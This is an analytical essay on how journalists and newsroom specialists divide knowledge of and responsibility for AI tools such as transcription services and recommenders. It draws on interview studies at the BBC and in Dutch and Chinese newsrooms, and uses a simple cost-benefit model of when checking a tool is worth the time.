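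Technical experience seems to help people judge AI more accurately. *From automation to transformation with AI tools* (2026), based on interviews with 14 news workers at the Danish publisher Berlingske Media, found that self-described technologists and data scientists had more realistic views of AI than self-described editors and journalists, who tended to credit it with too much power. *Between interest, uncertainty, and awareness* (2026), based on interviews with 21 executives, technicians and journalists at eight leading UK media organisations, found that people's professional roles almost never determined their views on AI. Both findings can be true, because an engineer and a reporter can share an opinion about where AI is taking journalism while only the engineer knows where a particular model tends to fail. That knowledge matters more than the opinion when choosing a tool. Both samples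 are small, and "realistic" in the Danish study is the researchers' assessment.

### What the BBC's specialists could explain

*Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025) found that specialists at the BBC knew a fair amount about these systems that they could pass on to journalists. If journalists there know little, the reason is probably not that specialists have little to tell them. Between September and December 2023, Cools interviewed 22 people for 45 to 75 minutes each and ran a workshop with six participants. The interviewees were mostly data scientists, designers, lawyers, data managers and staff who worked on responsible AI. Three were editorial leads, and none was an ordinary reporter. They talked mainly about recommenders, which at the BBC use open-source software and rely largely on collaborative filtering. At the time, the BBC did not allow staff to use generative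 AI tools such as ChatGPT for work.

The technical teams could say where their data came from, who had made which decision and how the recommendations developed. They held regular meetings to demonstrate their work to editorial teams. For a feature that pins items in the BBC Sounds audio app, they also had to fill in decision logs, which the BBC uses to keep data scientists and editorial staff in agreement. Editors contributed knowledge that the data did not supply. One editor described a recommender that followed a serious documentary about eating disorders with a light-hearted programme about liposuction.

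This is much more contact than Hartley and Bonde Thylstrup saw at Ekstra Bladet, but it mostly benefits people who work on the project. Cools's interviews suggest several reasons why explanations don't reach others.

The BBC put more effort into explaining its systems to the public than to its own staff. Interviewees connected this with the licence fee, which makes the BBC especially answerable to its audience. Designers worked on labels that would tell viewers why they were seeing a programme, while one of the lawyers said internal explanation got less emphasis. An editorial lead said colleagues were always in meetings. The same person said Microsoft's Copilot assistant is easy to use, but its limitations are harder to understand.

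Several specialists also worried that full disclosure would confuse colleagues as well as audiences. One designer was working on a scheme with four levels of detail, from basic information up to specialist access to raw data. This is sensible, but if only specialists decide what a reporter needs to know, the reporter can't tell what they have left out. A data scientist might well omit the time window of a "most read" list as a trivial detail, although an editor would want to know it.

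It was also unclear who was responsible for explaining the systems. Interviewees named the editorial policy unit, the responsible AI group and the legal department, and a designer had "no idea who's responsible now". Some teams first considered explanation at the prototype stage, after the main choices had been made, as the editors at MedieHuset had also found. In at least one case the BBC could not explain a tool because the large technology company that made it refused to disclose how it worked.

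The BBC has reorganised since. A governance framework for AI came into force in January 2024, and one interviewee expected it to bring a questionnaire and mandatory training. Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* describes a Responsible AI team under James Fletcher that covers governance and risk, principles and policy, and evaluation and data science. This should make it easier to find out whom to ask. Cools suggests that the framework could serve as a model for other media organisations, which may be right, but the interviews ended before it took effect and so cannot show how well it works. (The BBC studies are also closely connected. Cools worked inside the BBC's responsible innovation team, and thanks both Bronwyn Jones and Rhianne Jones for comments on the paper.)

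### What training can supply

If journalists defer to systems because they lack knowledge, more training seems the obvious answer, but only 32% of those in the Reuters Institute survey said their main outlet provided training on AI. Publicly owned outlets and those belonging to a conglomerate were more likely to offer it. More journalists said their outlet had guidelines on human oversight (44%) and on data privacy and security (43%), but only 27% said it had guidelines on bias and fairness.

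Jones, Jones and Luger argue that most of the training journalists receive addresses immediate needs, such as how to operate a new system. This helps them check outputs, but it treats them purely as users and leaves out how the system might affect their profession. They recommend a shared glossary, schemes that pair editorial and technical staff, and time off the rota for learning. Bronwyn Jones told The Journalist's Resource that journalists first need to be able to tell different types of AI apart. This seems right, because a speech recogniser, a recommender and a language model go wrong in different ways.

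In the UK survey, journalists who knew more about AI were more concerned about its ethical consequences, while those who used it daily were considerably less concerned. This hints that learning about AI and getting used to it have different effects, but the survey cannot establish what caused either pattern. Journalists who were less worried to begin with may simply have used AI more. Still, a course that mainly gets journalists using a tool could lead them to question it less.

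Journalists were also less worried about risks to personal data than about other risks. About 60% were extremely concerned about AI's effect on public trust in journalism, and 57% about its effect on the value of accuracy, but only 25% about accidentally exposing personal data. Training could probably raise awareness of this risk somewhat, since many reporters may never have considered where their audio files go.

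Even a well-trained reporter would need more than training to judge the transcription service from the earlier example.

| What she would need to know | Who could tell her | What training adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How speech recognition tends to fail | A teacher or an informed colleague | Most of the answer |
| Whether the vendor trains on the paper's uploads | The IT department | Knowing that she should ask |
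| How often the service mishears a regional accent | Nobody, until someone pools the corrections | Knowing what to record |
| How often the vendor's staff open recordings | The vendor, if it is willing | Very little |
| Why the service heard "fifteen" for "fifty" | Possibly nobody | An understanding of why it is hard to say |
| Whether faster transcripts justify the risk to sources | Editors and reporters, by deciding | Better-informed discussion |

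The accent question shows why personal experience is a poor substitute for records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the service gets an important detail wrong in 10% of interviews with speakers of one accent and in 2% of interviews with everyone else. A careful reporter who interviews ten speakers with that accent has about a 35% chance of finding no such errors (0.9 to the power of ten). If she also interviews ten other people, she has about an 18% chance of finding at least one error there. She could easily fail to notice that the accent matters, or even conclude that the service handles it better. If 40 reporters each did the same and pooled their corrections, they would expect about 40 errors in 400 interviews with the first group and eight in 400 with the second. That difference would be hard to miss, even for someone with no knowledge of machine learning.

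A course can teach a reporter which questions to ask a vendor about its system, but it cannot make the vendor answer. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, a review of research, finds that newsroom policies are poorly equipped to deal with subtle biases in third-party tools. Even the engineers who built a large neural network often cannot say exactly how it arrived at a given output, though they know its training data and structure.

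Journalists, however, may already be better qualified than the IT department to judge the risk to sources. They need a few facts about the service and a chance to take part in the decision, which a course in machine learning doesn't provide. Much the same is true of editors and the weights in a recommender.

Training is still worthwhile because it can make journalists aware of systems they had overlooked, correct some of their expectations and help them ask better questions. It may also lead some to defer more, reasonably, once they see how much work it takes to test a speech recogniser properly.

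Journalists can also have power over tools without understanding them. In the Chinese newsrooms that Xiao and colleagues studied, journalists tended to skip the technical details and judge AI by its output. One said that checking this output was no different from editing a human colleague's text. These journalists dominated decision-making even though they took no part in designing the tools, and the technologists had little standing. Ignorance of the technology did not make the journalists defer in general, but it did make their decisions less effective, because the two groups had no shared language for turning journalistic values into something a machine could use. Technologists repeatedly confirmed a project's goals with the journalists, who were often still disappointed by the finished tool.

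## Time pressure and the cost of checking

Suppose the reporter with the anonymous hospital source has learned from a good course what to ask about the transcription service. To get answers, she still has to read the vendor's terms, find out which plan the newspaper pays for and persuade someone in IT to check the account's settings. That could take four hours, in a week when she owes her editor three stories. She may be right to skip these checks, even if she cares about the risk and has no special faith in the IT department.

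### When a check is worth the time

A simple model shows why. Let p be the chance that the system has a serious fault, d the chance that this person would find the fault by checking, L the loss that finding it would avoid, and c the cost of the check. With L and c both in hours of work, the check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

Here is an example with invented numbers. The service has a 2% chance of a serious fault, and the newspaper would spend 400 hours handling complaints, replacing the tool and repairing relations with sources if one occurred. The reporter knows little about software contracts, so she has only a 10% chance of finding the fault. Her check would save 0.8 hours on average (0.02 × 0.1 × 400) but take four, so she skips it. A security specialist has an 80% chance of finding the fault and needs only two hours. The specialist's check would save 6.4 hours on average, so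 the specialist does it.

The reporter and the specialist can agree about the risk and care equally about the newspaper, yet reach opposite decisions about whether to check. The reporter's check is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault exceeds 10%, whereas the specialist's is worthwhile above about 0.6%. It is therefore sensible to leave the check to the specialist, provided the specialist actually makes it.

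The same arithmetic explains why a reporter who never looks at the settings may check every transcript. Suppose 30% of transcripts contain an error that matters, she catches nine in ten of these errors, and a printed error takes two hours to correct. Checking a transcript then saves about 32 minutes on average and takes perhaps 15.

Surveys suggest that people do check AI output fairly often. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified what a language model told them, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. The stakes and the perceived risk influenced their choice, which fits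 the model. Those who didn't check mostly seemed to lack the knowledge to do it, so their d was low. (Both studies rely on what people say they do, and neither is about journalists or about choosing tools.)

The formula is only an illustration, but it resembles a cost-benefit account that researchers have tested. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who accept wrong AI answers are often making a strategic choice about effort, not just showing a cognitive bias. In its five experiments, 731 online participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

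In hard mazes, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a highlighted line showed the AI's proposed path. In easy mazes the line made no difference, presumably because people could already check the answer with little effort. Written directions ("left, left, up") didn't help, since following them was nearly as much work as solving the maze. When the display marked in blue where the AI's path went through a wall, nobody accepted the wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for a correct maze.

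These results support the idea that c and L affect whether people check. But the participants were checking outputs, and each maze had a right answer that they could find by looking harder. The direction of the effects probably carries over to decisions about tools, but not their size.

The model also leaves out deadlines, which make each hour more valuable. The specialist's 80% chance of noticing a problem may hold for login security but fall to 10% for a setting that breaks a promise to a source. Hours are also a poor measure of what a source can lose. If the reporter's other numbers stay the same, her check becomes worthwhile once L exceeds 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. A hospital employee who loses her job over a leaked recording could easily lose more than that. For this interview, a conscientious reporter should probably spend the four hours checking, or transcribe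 the recording on her own computer, which may well be quicker.

### Fifty users and one fault

The calculation so far includes the whole newspaper's loss. Suppose that fifty people use the service and would share the 400 hours equally, at eight hours each. If each person considers only their own eight hours, the check looks far less worthwhile.

| Who checks | Cost of the check | Average saving for all fifty | Average saving for the checker |
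| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A reporter (d = 0.1) | 4 hours | 0.8 hours | About 1 minute |
| A user with the specialist's skills (d = 0.8) | 2 hours | 6.4 hours | About 8 minutes |

A skilled user would spend two hours checking to save eight minutes of their own time, so nobody checks, even though one skilled check would save the group more than six hours. Economists would call such a check a public good, which people tend to undersupply when each of them has to do all the work for a fraction of the benefit.

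Telling everyone to check is a bad solution. If all fifty users checked with the reporter's skill, and their chances of success were independent, somebody would almost certainly find the fault (1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%). But the checking would take 200 hours and save just under eight on average. Their chances wouldn't be independent in practice, because reporters with similar training tend to miss the same things. Journalists probably wouldn't follow a policy that made each of them responsible for vetting tools, and it would waste a great deal of time if they did.

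Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made a related argument about computer security in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He argued that people who ignore advice about passwords and suspicious web addresses are rational, rather than lazy or in need of better education as was usually assumed, because following the advice takes more time and effort than it saves. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. Advice that prevents the attack entirely is then worth following only if it takes each user less than one second a day. Herley also observed that US banks covered nearly all the money customers lost to online fraud, so customers had even less to gain from being careful.

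The newsroom differs from Herley's cases in two ways. In those cases, the total effort exceeded the total loss, so the advice was bad for users as a group. With the transcription service, the group would benefit from one good check but not from fifty mediocre ones. Banks also protected their customers from loss, whereas the person most exposed in the newsroom case is the hospital employee, who doesn't use the software and has no say in choosing it. A reporter who counts only her own inconvenience will therefore underestimate L by a wide margin.

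Herley also thought that people have a limited amount of effort to put into security, so once they reach that limit, they can follow new advice only by dropping some of the old. That seems true of newsrooms as well. A reporter who spends four hours checking the transcription service has four fewer hours to check what her sources told her.

### Why nobody corrects the estimate

The reporter's decision depends on p, and she has little idea what p is. Suppose she thinks it is 2% when it is really 15%. At 15%, her check would save 0.15 × 0.1 × 400 = 6 hours on average and be worth making. But she would have to look into the system to learn the true figure, and she doesn't look because her estimate is so low.

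Years of trouble-free use are only weak evidence that a system has no such faults, since many of them never show in the transcripts. Suppose a fault has a 5% chance of coming to light in any given year. Someone who initially puts the chance of a fault at 15% should lower that estimate only to about 14.4% after a year without visible problems. Starting from the same 15%, a specialist's check that finds nothing should lower it to about 3.4%, and the reporter's own check to about 13.7%. In practice, people likely treat a year without visible problems as much better evidence than it is.

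Biswas (2026) simulated a similar problem in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*. In each round, 400 users could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. Those who verified learned how good the answer was, while those who accepted it unchecked received a weaker signal that erred towards optimism. When the AI was poor, users who hadn't been verifying its answers therefore ended up trusting it somewhat more than those who had.

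The larger effect came from other users. Biswas made accepting unchecked answers more attractive when users could see their neighbours doing it. As this influence rose from zero to its highest setting, the share of choices that involved verification fell from 29% to 0.2%. The same could plausibly happen in a newsroom. If fifty colleagues upload their interviews every day, each may take the others' lack of concern as a sign that the service is safe, although none of them has checked.

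Cheaper checking was the weakest of the three remedies in the simulation. It raised verification from 4% to 12%, whereas making other people's checks visible raised it to 100%. This seems to conflict with the maze experiments, where cheaper checking worked well, but the maze participants worked alone and had no colleagues to copy. The ranking also depends on how strongly Biswas set each remedy, and the visibility setting was a strong one. In the same conditions, the model's overreliance was more sensitive to the cost of verification than to any other parameter. So it would be a mistake to conclude that cost doesn't matter. (The simulation has no data from real workers, and it assumes the learning problem from the start.)

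### Ten people in one local newsroom

The best evidence on how journalists weigh this comes from a very small study. For *Gradual Voluntary Participation*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) interviewed ten people at an independent local newsroom in continental Europe for about an hour each. Eight were journalists, one of whom also had a technical role, and the other two were the newsroom's director and social media manager. The interviews covered generative AI in general, and questions about taking part in decisions came up repeatedly.

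Eight of the ten were willing to take part if the work fell within paid hours and counted as part of the job, and some set limits on how much responsibility they would accept. One journalist, P6, was interested but said it was extra work that the newsroom should pay for. P9 wanted to take courses but could not find the time: "I'm already stretched thin, I never disconnect, I'm always on call." P10 wanted to join the discussions but not to be a coordinator, and regarded everything outside journalism as an appendage to the job.

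Paying reporters for the time they spend checking tools addresses part of the shared-cost problem. A reporter who checks a tool in the evening gives up her own time, and her colleagues get most of the benefit. If she checks it during working hours, the newspaper, which stands to lose most of the 400 hours, pays for her time. But payment doesn't make her better at finding faults, so on the numbers above, the newspaper should still send the specialist.

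Most of the ten participants wanted to know what the newsroom allowed, who decided, and what would happen when something went wrong; they weren't asking to inspect software. P1 wanted guidelines on what a journalist must not do with AI, and had got none from the generic courses that earn professional credits. Reporters who worked in the field cared more about having clear rules than about helping to write them. This is sensible because each reporter can read a rule against uploading confidential interviews in ten seconds instead of doing the four-hour check.

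The participants disagreed most about dealing with vendors. P2 and P3 wanted a direct line to technology companies so that they could report errors and explain what journalists need. Others, including P10, preferred to leave this to someone else, such as product managers, innovation teams, the people responsible for newsroom standards, or professional organisations that could collect feedback from many journalists. That would be efficient, because one person can learn how a vendor works and then pass on many people's complaints. It differs from delegated trust, because a journalist who sends a complaint through a product manager has already judged the tool and delegates only the delivery of the complaint.

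Sorrentino and colleagues describe a "perception gap" between the formal chance to take part and the conditions under which taking part feels worthwhile. To close it, they propose a framework called Gradual Voluntary Participation, which maps participation on a grid rather than the ladder of increasing power that older models often use. One axis measures depth, from commenting on policy, through shaping procedures and helping to adapt a tool, to building lasting arrangements such as audit logs or clauses in vendor contracts. The other measures scope, from a single desk, through the whole organisation, to the profession and the public. A reporter could help write her desk's rules on transcription and take part in nothing else, without anyone treating this as a failure.

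Five principles apply across the grid. Newsrooms should recognise people who take part, but should not press others to do so. They should also revisit their values regularly and teach staff about AI on the job. Journalists should keep the power to override the system, and records should show who decided what.

The framework gives more weight to workload than most proposals for involving staff in AI, and it makes participation voluntary as a direct result of the interviews. But nobody has tried it in a newsroom yet. Regular reviews, logs and peer networks all take time, which these journalists lacked. Sorrentino and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and also that managers in a hurry may bypass the process and that the framework has no means of enforcement. The shared-cost problem also suggests that staff would do too little of this work voluntarily. A newsroom that adopted the framework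 would still need to assign somebody to do the essential checks.

### Where the "no time" figures come from

Larger samples provide similar but less detailed evidence. Ruzicka's *Integrating Emerging Technology in Newsrooms Must Preserve Journalistic Agency* describes interviews with more than 70 journalism professionals, mainly in the US, from print, television, radio and digital outlets. One said journalists now have to be a "Swiss army knife", and Ruzicka thinks shrinking staffs and a faster news cycle leave them little energy for planning ahead.

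When Ruzicka asked about the ideal future relationship between journalism and AI, the vast majority described better versions of what they already used, such as more accurate transcription. A small number wanted no relationship at all. Only a few had broader ideas, such as a technology organisation run by journalists, and most of them worked in leadership or product roles. Lack of time could explain this, but so could the nature of the job, because product managers are paid to imagine new products. Ruzicka's short essay doesn't break down the answers, so it doesn't show which matters more.

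Several trade outlets have reported that 77% of respondents to a survey named lack of time as a barrier to AI training in newsrooms. The survey had 23 respondents, according to JournalismUK's Jacob Granger. CMOtech UK's *Journalists seek balance as AI adoption grows amid ethical concerns* (2025), one of the reports that cited the 77% figure, gave more than a dozen percentages without the number of respondents.

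The original publisher was Trint, which sells AI tools to newsrooms and is one of the four transcription companies that the Freedom of the Press Foundation examined. Trint's *A New Era for Journalists* (November 2025) introduces a report based on conversations with 23 newsroom professionals and academics. No whole number out of 23 comes to 77%, but 17 out of 22 does, so one person probably skipped the question. Those 22 weren't a random sample of journalists, and even if they had been, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 90%.

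According to MediaPost, 77% chose the answer "Lack of time/competing priorities", which would cover both someone who has no free hour and someone whose editor prefers another story.

Press Gazette reports that the Future Newsrooms Study 2026, by the consultancy FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, found different obstacles to AI adoption. In that survey, 61% of respondents blamed a lack of technical skills or expertise, 52% cultural resistance or scepticism, and 45% unclear uses or strategy. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because this one asked about adopting AI, not about training or scrutiny. Neither provides much evidence about why journalists leave tool decisions alone.

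### Whether lack of time is the real reason

People often say they have no time for things they don't want to do, and "no time" is a more respectable answer to give a researcher than "I don't care" or "I wouldn't understand it". A reporter may also really lack the time because of her managers' decisions, since they set the rota and decide how many stories she has to produce.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used generative AI at work why they did or didn't think critically about it. People could give several reasons. Trust in or reliance on the AI came up in 83 people's answers and difficulty inspecting the response in 58, compared with 44 for lack of time. Only 11 said that scrutiny wasn't part of their job. These workers came from many occupations and were describing checks on AI output, so the proportions could be quite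 different for journalists and decisions about tools. Still, the results suggest that more time alone would leave much of the problem unsolved.

To find out, an IT department could write a one-page summary of the transcription service's settings, which takes five minutes to read, and count how many reporters open it. If most do, the four hours were probably the obstacle. If hardly anyone does, lack of time is a poor explanation, and researchers would need to ask the reporters what they expected to happen if they found a problem. A reporter who thinks nobody would act on her complaint avoids no loss by finding the fault, so her L is zero and the check isn't worthwhile however much free time she has.

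Researchers could also compare busy and quiet weeks. If reporters ask IT more questions in the quiet weeks, time is a constraint. Giving some staff protected hours and others none would be a stronger test, especially if the hours came without a workshop. The BBC journalists who became more engaged when researchers gave them time also had experts with them and a structured discussion, so it's hard to say which made the difference.

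How an organisation allocates staff time can show whether time pressure is a management choice. Purchasing records could show whether anyone had time set aside to examine a tool before the newspaper bought it. Training records could show whether staff spent two days learning to operate it and none discussing its risks. Targets set by an employer can also leave workers short of time, as they did for a sales representative who told Lee and colleagues about having to meet a daily quota or risk dismissal, and using AI for speed with little room to think about the results.

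It would be especially useful to know what happens to the time AI saves. In the Reuters Institute survey of UK journalists, frequent AI users were more likely than others to say they worked on low-level tasks too often, and they were no more satisfied with the time they had for complex work. The survey can't show what caused this, because overloaded journalists may be more likely to turn to AI, and checking AI output is also a chore. But if a transcription service saves a reporter three hours a week and her editor asks for another story, the newspaper gives up three hours it could have used to examine the service.

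## Confidence in specialists and the transfer of responsibility

A reporter may not look into a transcription service, even when she has time, because she believes someone in IT already has. This differs from being short of time, when she might skip a check she still wants to make. Her confidence also affects whom she expects to answer for the service if something goes wrong, and that person may not know she expects this of them.

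### How a specialist comes to answer for a system

Suppose an IT support engineer sets up a newspaper's transcription accounts. His colleagues soon conclude from his job that he is the person who deals with transcription, since they have no record of what he examined. They then send him their questions, which are mostly about passwords and missing files. This is efficient because he usually knows the answers.

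Because the specialist answers his colleagues' questions, they have less reason to learn how the service works. After a year he knows far more about it, but they know about as little as before and can't easily judge his answers. When an editor wonders whether the service is safe for confidential interviews, she assumes that finding out is his job too.

Nothing that happened earlier supports her assumption. Someone can know how a service works without having the power to choose it or a duty to answer for it. *FAccT-Checked* similarly divides editorial authority into decision rights, epistemic warrant (whose claims to knowledge others accept) and responsibility. In this example, the engineer has the knowledge, a finance manager may have chosen the service on price, and nobody has agreed to answer for it.

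When one person delegates a task, another normally accepts it. But the editor has handed the engineer the question of source protection without telling him. If asked, the engineer would probably say that he looks after the accounts and that editors decide what to upload.

None of the interview studies follows a newsroom through this whole sequence, but between them they contain some evidence for each step.

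### Knowledge silos at four Dutch news organisations

The clearest examples come from the Dutch study of knowledge silos, which now has a peer-reviewed version, *Knowledge Silos as a Barrier to Responsible AI Practices in Journalism?* (Dodds, Vandendaele and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used LinkedIn to approach people who worked with AI daily, then asked participants to recommend others (snowball sampling). They conducted four interviews each at de Telegraaf, de Volkskrant and the public broadcaster NOS, and two at the commercial broadcaster RTL Nederland. The interviews averaged about an hour.

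The researchers sort silos by the boundary that knowledge fails to cross.

| Type of silo | Boundary | Example from the interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizontal | Between peers with different specialities | An editor at de Telegraaf could not explain the machine learning tools in use and pointed to an IT colleague |
| Vertical | Between levels of the hierarchy | A tech-savvy journalist thought most editors had no idea what AI is |
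| Internal | Between parts of one organisation | A respondent at de Volkskrant placed the handling of readers' data in another department |
| External | Between a news organisation and outside bodies, such as its parent company | A journalist at de Volkskrant thought its owner, DPG, was busy with AI but the editorial office was not |

These types overlap, so the examples are more useful than the labels. The gap between editors and IT staff, for instance, is both horizontal and internal, and Dodds and colleagues call it horizontal in one place and vertical in another.

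The IT colleague who "knows about numbers" could probably understand the tool, but that doesn't show he has examined it. A social media editor at NOS also didn't know how the technology worked, and said that "we have tech editors for that", who could explain it well. Asking a specialist doesn't by itself transfer responsibility, because the explanation may help the editor judge the technology. It matters whether the editor gets an answer they can use.

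The person with the most authority may know the least about AI tools. An editor at RTL described thinking in a management office about what editors should do about AI, while the journalists already understood the tools better from using them.

The respondent at de Volkskrant said they never used readers' private data themselves, and that if anyone collected it, "it happens in another department". Dodds and colleagues read this as part of a wider habit of assuming that compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is somebody else's concern. The respondent may well be right about which department collects the data, but a tracker on an article about addiction can reveal something about the reader regardless of which department installed it.

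An editor at the same newspaper (quite possibly the same person, since the two quotations are very similar) felt uneasy about the collection of personal data. When readers complained about cookies, the editor always replied that the company handled their data strictly according to the law, and referred further questions to the legal department. This assurance rested on the editor's trust in the lawyers, but a reader who received it might reasonably suppose that the editor had looked into the matter.

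The interviewee who relied on "European legislation" went further, trusting a law without knowing which one. A law can be a good reason for confidence if somebody knows what it requires and has checked that the newspaper complies. Even then, a journalist can break a promise to a source by using a legal tool.

Dodds and colleagues also report a belief among people without technical expertise that AI is "too complex to learn", which persisted alongside training courses. The researchers don't quote a particular interviewee who held this belief, but if people do hold it, it would help to explain why they stop learning once they have a specialist to ask.

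In their 2024 preprint, Dodds and colleagues concluded that journalists "often defer" responsibility for the ethical implementation of AI to the tech or legal team. In the published article, they changed this to "sometimes deferred" and called their evidence exploratory. "Sometimes" seems the better word, since neither version reports how many of the 14 interviewees did this.

Fourteen interviews are enough to show that deference happens. If one journalist in five deferred in this way, a random sample of 14 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. They are much less useful for showing how common it is. If three of the 14 had deferred, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 51%, and that calculation assumes a random sample. People who use AI every day and recommend one another to researchers probably know more about it than their colleagues, so the study may well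 understate how little everyone else knows. (*Lost in translation*, which drew on interviews with 25 Dutch news organisations, also found knowledge-based barriers. It is about the adoption of AI in investigative journalism, so it says little about who answers for a tool.)

### Three departments and one recording

Departments can also each do their own job properly and still leave a gap between them. Here is how that might happen with the recording of the hospital employee:

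| Department | What it checks | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IT | Login security and reliability | The lawyers have read the terms on how the vendor may use recordings |
| Legal | Whether the contract contains the clauses that the law requires | Reporters don't upload anything they have promised to keep confidential |
| Newsroom | Whether the transcript matches the recording | IT and legal have approved the service for interviews |

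In this invented case, the contract lets the vendor train on recordings unless a customer opts out, and nobody has opted out. To notice the problem, someone would have to know about the contract term, the account setting and the reporter's promise to her source. The lawyers know about the term, the IT department can see the setting, and only the reporter knows about the promise.

All three departments are competent, and their assumptions about one another are fairly reasonable. Adding a fourth could make things worse, because each department would have one more colleague to rely on. Dodds and colleagues recommend a "many hands" approach, in which departments cooperate and exchange knowledge. That would help here if someone were also assigned to put the three facts together.

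### A newsroom that kept journalists out of design

In the Dutch examples, responsibility seems to shift towards specialists without anyone deciding that it should. At one of the five Chinese news organisations that Xiao and colleagues studied, this shift was a policy. J14, the journalist who doubted that writing news required any understanding of machine learning, said the newsroom had "consciously reduced the level of journalist intervention in AI design". The technologists led on technical decisions, while the journalists concentrated on defining broader goals and needs.

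J14 reasoned that people without expertise cannot effectively lead experts, and that trying to do so inevitably leads to mistakes. For many technical decisions this is a good argument. A political reporter who insists on a particular training method because she read about it somewhere will probably make the tool worse.

The argument is weaker when a technical decision contains an editorial one, as choosing the weights in a recommender does. T3, one of the technologists, described a journalist who wanted a tool to "enhance news fairness". T3 asked whether that meant equal representation or avoiding biased language, but got replies like "Just make sure it's fair" and had to guess. Any guess would have decided what fair coverage meant for that tool. By J14's own principle, T3 was the wrong person to make that decision, because journalists are supposed to be the experts on fair coverage.

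Xiao and colleagues accept that J14's arrangement reduces errors and speeds up development, but warn that technologists can go without repeated feedback from journalists, so the finished tool may not suit the people who have to use it. T5, another technologist, built a recommendation algorithm to "reduce selective exposure" by giving readers a more varied selection. The journalist on the project had wanted readers to engage with different perspectives, and complained of getting only more random recommendations.

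T5 said "I don't think that's my fault" if a product fails to meet journalistic standards that nobody has explained, and blamed communication between the two groups. This seems fair, and it suggests how a transfer of responsibility looks to the person receiving it. The journalists believe the technologists are taking care of the design, while the technologists believe they have built what the journalists asked for. Technologists had suspected that some of their tools were not working for journalists, but they learned only in the researchers' workshops that journalists had never told them why.

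Technologists also deferred to journalists, who dominated decisions in these newsrooms. T4 said that technologists rarely took part in early discussions. T5 described an unspoken rule that journalists know best, and hesitated to mention better solutions. Because each group respected the other's expertise, journalists left the design to technologists, technologists kept quiet about the goals, and the mismatch between goal and design could easily go unmentioned.

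J14's newsroom fits this pattern. Its journalists gave up responsibility for the design, but they could still set the task and complain about the result.

The technologists also relied on data annotators. None of the three annotators in the study had taken part in a formal meeting about tool design. One, W1, spent ten hours a day labelling news data and said, "I have no idea what data I'm labeling." If the labels reflect poor news judgment, the annotator has no way to know, and the technologist may lack the journalistic knowledge to notice.

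J14's account comes from one person in one newsroom. Xiao and colleagues did not compare that newsroom with others that kept journalists involved in design, so it is hard to say how much of the disappointment with the tools comes from the policy. Vague requests like the one T3 received would cause trouble under almost any policy.

### Dutch journalists who test tools and write rules

*On Controlled Change* gives a much more reassuring account of Dutch newsrooms. It draws on 13 interviews with people from nine organisations, including NOS, RTL, de Volkskrant and DPG. The interviews took place between May and August 2023 and averaged about 34 minutes. The researchers took the phrase "controlled change" from an editor-in-chief and used it to describe how journalists set the terms on which AI enters their work. They found journalists doing this by writing adaptable guidelines, experimenting with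 tools and assessing what AI can and cannot do.

P8, an editor, called the newsroom's guidelines a "living document" that the staff might think differently about in six months. The newsroom had brought data scientists to the news floor to explain what was possible and help think about ethical frameworks, but P8 added that "we have to sketch them ourselves". P8's newsroom asked specialists for their knowledge but kept responsibility for the ethical question, which is nearly the opposite of what happened to the support engineer.

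At another interviewee's newsroom, small groups of colleagues met to write prompts together. P1, a journalist, asked ChatGPT for article ideas about a year of war in Ukraine and found some of its ten suggestions useful. P5, a technology journalist, objected to having a model summarise 30 pages of documents, arguing that journalists are paid to read documents critically. P5 also warned colleagues about "blindly trusting such systems".

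Most of this scrutiny is about how to use a model, including which tasks to give it, how to write the prompt and whether the output is any good. The interviews contain much less about how newsrooms choose tools. In P3's newsroom, journalists and editors drew up a wishlist of tasks AI might do for them and sent it to the IT department. "We hope they can pay attention to this and start testing," said P3, the editor-in-chief. The journalists had set the goals, as in J14's newsroom, but the IT department would do the testing, and even the editor-in-chief could only hope that it would start. P3 doesn't say who would decide whether a tool had passed.

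### How far the studies conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the interviewees were discussing different things. Those who deferred in the silo study were mostly talking about how a system works or what happens to readers' data, while those in *On Controlled Change* were mostly talking about prompts, outputs and rules for use. The reporter with the hospital source could join every prompt-writing session, follow a rule to check every transcript, and still know nothing about the vendor's terms.

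This doesn't explain everything, because the silo study also includes journalists who took part in tool decisions. Editorial and product staff at de Telegraaf discussed which tools to use and arranged demonstrations by several suppliers. An editor there wanted any test of a tool that cuts a 700-word article to 500 words to establish whether the result was journalistically acceptable. This is the same newspaper where an editor pointed to the colleague who knew about numbers. Both accounts can be accurate, since someone can judge how well a tool shortens an article without having any idea how it works. (A supplier's demonstration is also likely to include mainly what the supplier wants customers to see.)

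The choice of interviewees probably matters as well. *On Controlled Change* quotes six people, including an editor-in-chief, an innovation director and a data editor. People who write the rules will naturally describe a newsroom that has rules. At de Volkskrant, which is in both samples, a technology journalist told Dodds and colleagues that there was no "very solid conversation or any kind of guidelines". The newspaper may have written its guidelines later, or P8's living document may belong to another organisation. Guidelines may also have existed without reaching this journalist, which would itself be a silo.

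The type of tool also matters. *On Controlled Change* focuses on generative AI, and its interviews took place within a year of ChatGPT's release. Anyone can test a chatbot by typing into it, but a reporter has no similar way to test an advertising tracker or a recommender.

The two Dutch studies also started from different ideas, one exploring how silos affect responsible AI and the other using professional authority as its framework, so each was likely to capture different parts of the same newsrooms. Because Tomás Dodds and Wang Ngai Yeung worked on both, and the organisations overlapped, the studies should carry less weight than two independent studies of Dutch journalism would.

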